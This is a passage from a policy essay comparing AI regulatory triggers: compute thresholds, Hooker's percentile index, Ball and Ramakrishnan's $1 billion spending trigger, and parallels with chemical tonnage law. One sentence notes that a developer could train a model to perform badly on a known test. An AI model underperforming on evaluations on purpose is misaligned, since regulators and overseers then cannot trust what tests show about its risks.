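Hooker argues that a fixed number suits something stable, such as babies' birth weights, but not a relationship that changes as quickly as the one between compute and performance. Hooker would therefore replace fixed compute thresholds with an index of several measures, including tests for the specific risks that worry a government, and apply extra scrutiny to the top 5% to 10% of models each year. That cutoff would adjust automatically, like the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60% of median income.

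Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a first filter. An index that includes test results can't be calculated until the model exists, and a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test. Transformer adds that testing every model directly would waste effort on thousands of harmless ones and hurt start-ups most.

A percentile also depends on which models the regulator counts. If developers release 200 models in a year, the top tenth is 20 models, but if they also release 1,800 small ones, it grows to 200, although nothing has changed at the frontier. Hooker's index would work better as a second step, applied to models above some modest amount of compute.

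### Ball's company-based trigger

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, sees a dilemma in any compute threshold. If lawmakers keep raising it, it covers only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If lawmakers leave it alone, it eventually covers much of the industry. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepts a threshold as a temporary way to get leading laboratories to talk to the government, but not as a basis for rules that impose real costs. Heim and Koessler reply that even when companies already test their models, governments may want to verify their claims about those tests.

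Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Anthropic's later federal proposal uses the same figure as one of its two financial tests, but also keeps a compute threshold.

A good argument for regulating AI developers rather than individual models is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A rival state might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or a company might combine two models that are fairly harmless alone. Proponents compare AI developers with banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A covered developer would report at regular intervals, so nobody would have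 to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

The paper's case against compute is partly out of date. It defines training compute as the compute used before reinforcement learning, whereas the laws in force also count the compute used during reinforcement learning. The paper's objection about small models doesn't depend on that definition, and R1 supports that objection.

A developer could try to avoid a company-based trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have long experience with such arrangements, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. They say they have no very good answer for dangerous models from smaller companies. Magic, for example, whose largest run cost about $4 million, could presumably keep its spending far below the $1 billion trigger.

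They also expect a spending trigger to need updating much less often than a compute threshold, which seems too optimistic. Heim and Koessler report that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, or grows 1.4-fold a year. Training compute is growing fourfold a year, so the cost of the largest runs would rise about 2.9-fold a year and take 26 months to grow tenfold, compared with 20 months for compute. Total research spending may grow more slowly because it includes salaries, but a fixed $1 billion trigger would still cover more companies every year.

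In chemical law's terms, spending measures neither a model's hazard nor exposure to it. It shows which companies are doing the most ambitious work and can afford to comply. It could complement a compute threshold, much as the states' revenue floors already do, but a regulator couldn't use it to decide which model to test.

### When the chemical precedent holds

| Feature of a tonnage threshold | Does it carry over to compute? | Condition |
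|---|---|---|
| Firms can estimate the amount in advance | Yes | The law says which stages of training count |
| It picks out what to test | Mostly | New dangers appear first in models above the threshold |
| It limits harm from what it leaves out | No | The law would also have to cover users and copies |
| A unit means the same every year | No | Officials would have to revise the threshold regularly |

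Whether the condition about new dangers holds can depend on where lawmakers set the threshold. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also by Ball, probably goes too far in saying that model-based thresholds would not have captured the first reasoning models. OpenAI is thought to have built o1 on GPT-4o, which Epoch AI places at about 4 × 10^25 operations. If so, o1 was above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and quite possibly below the American one of 10^26. R1, which was below both, matched o1 four months after o1's preview. A regulator using the EU's threshold could have tested the new kind of model before a freely downloadable version existed, whereas one using the American threshold might have had no reason to examine it.
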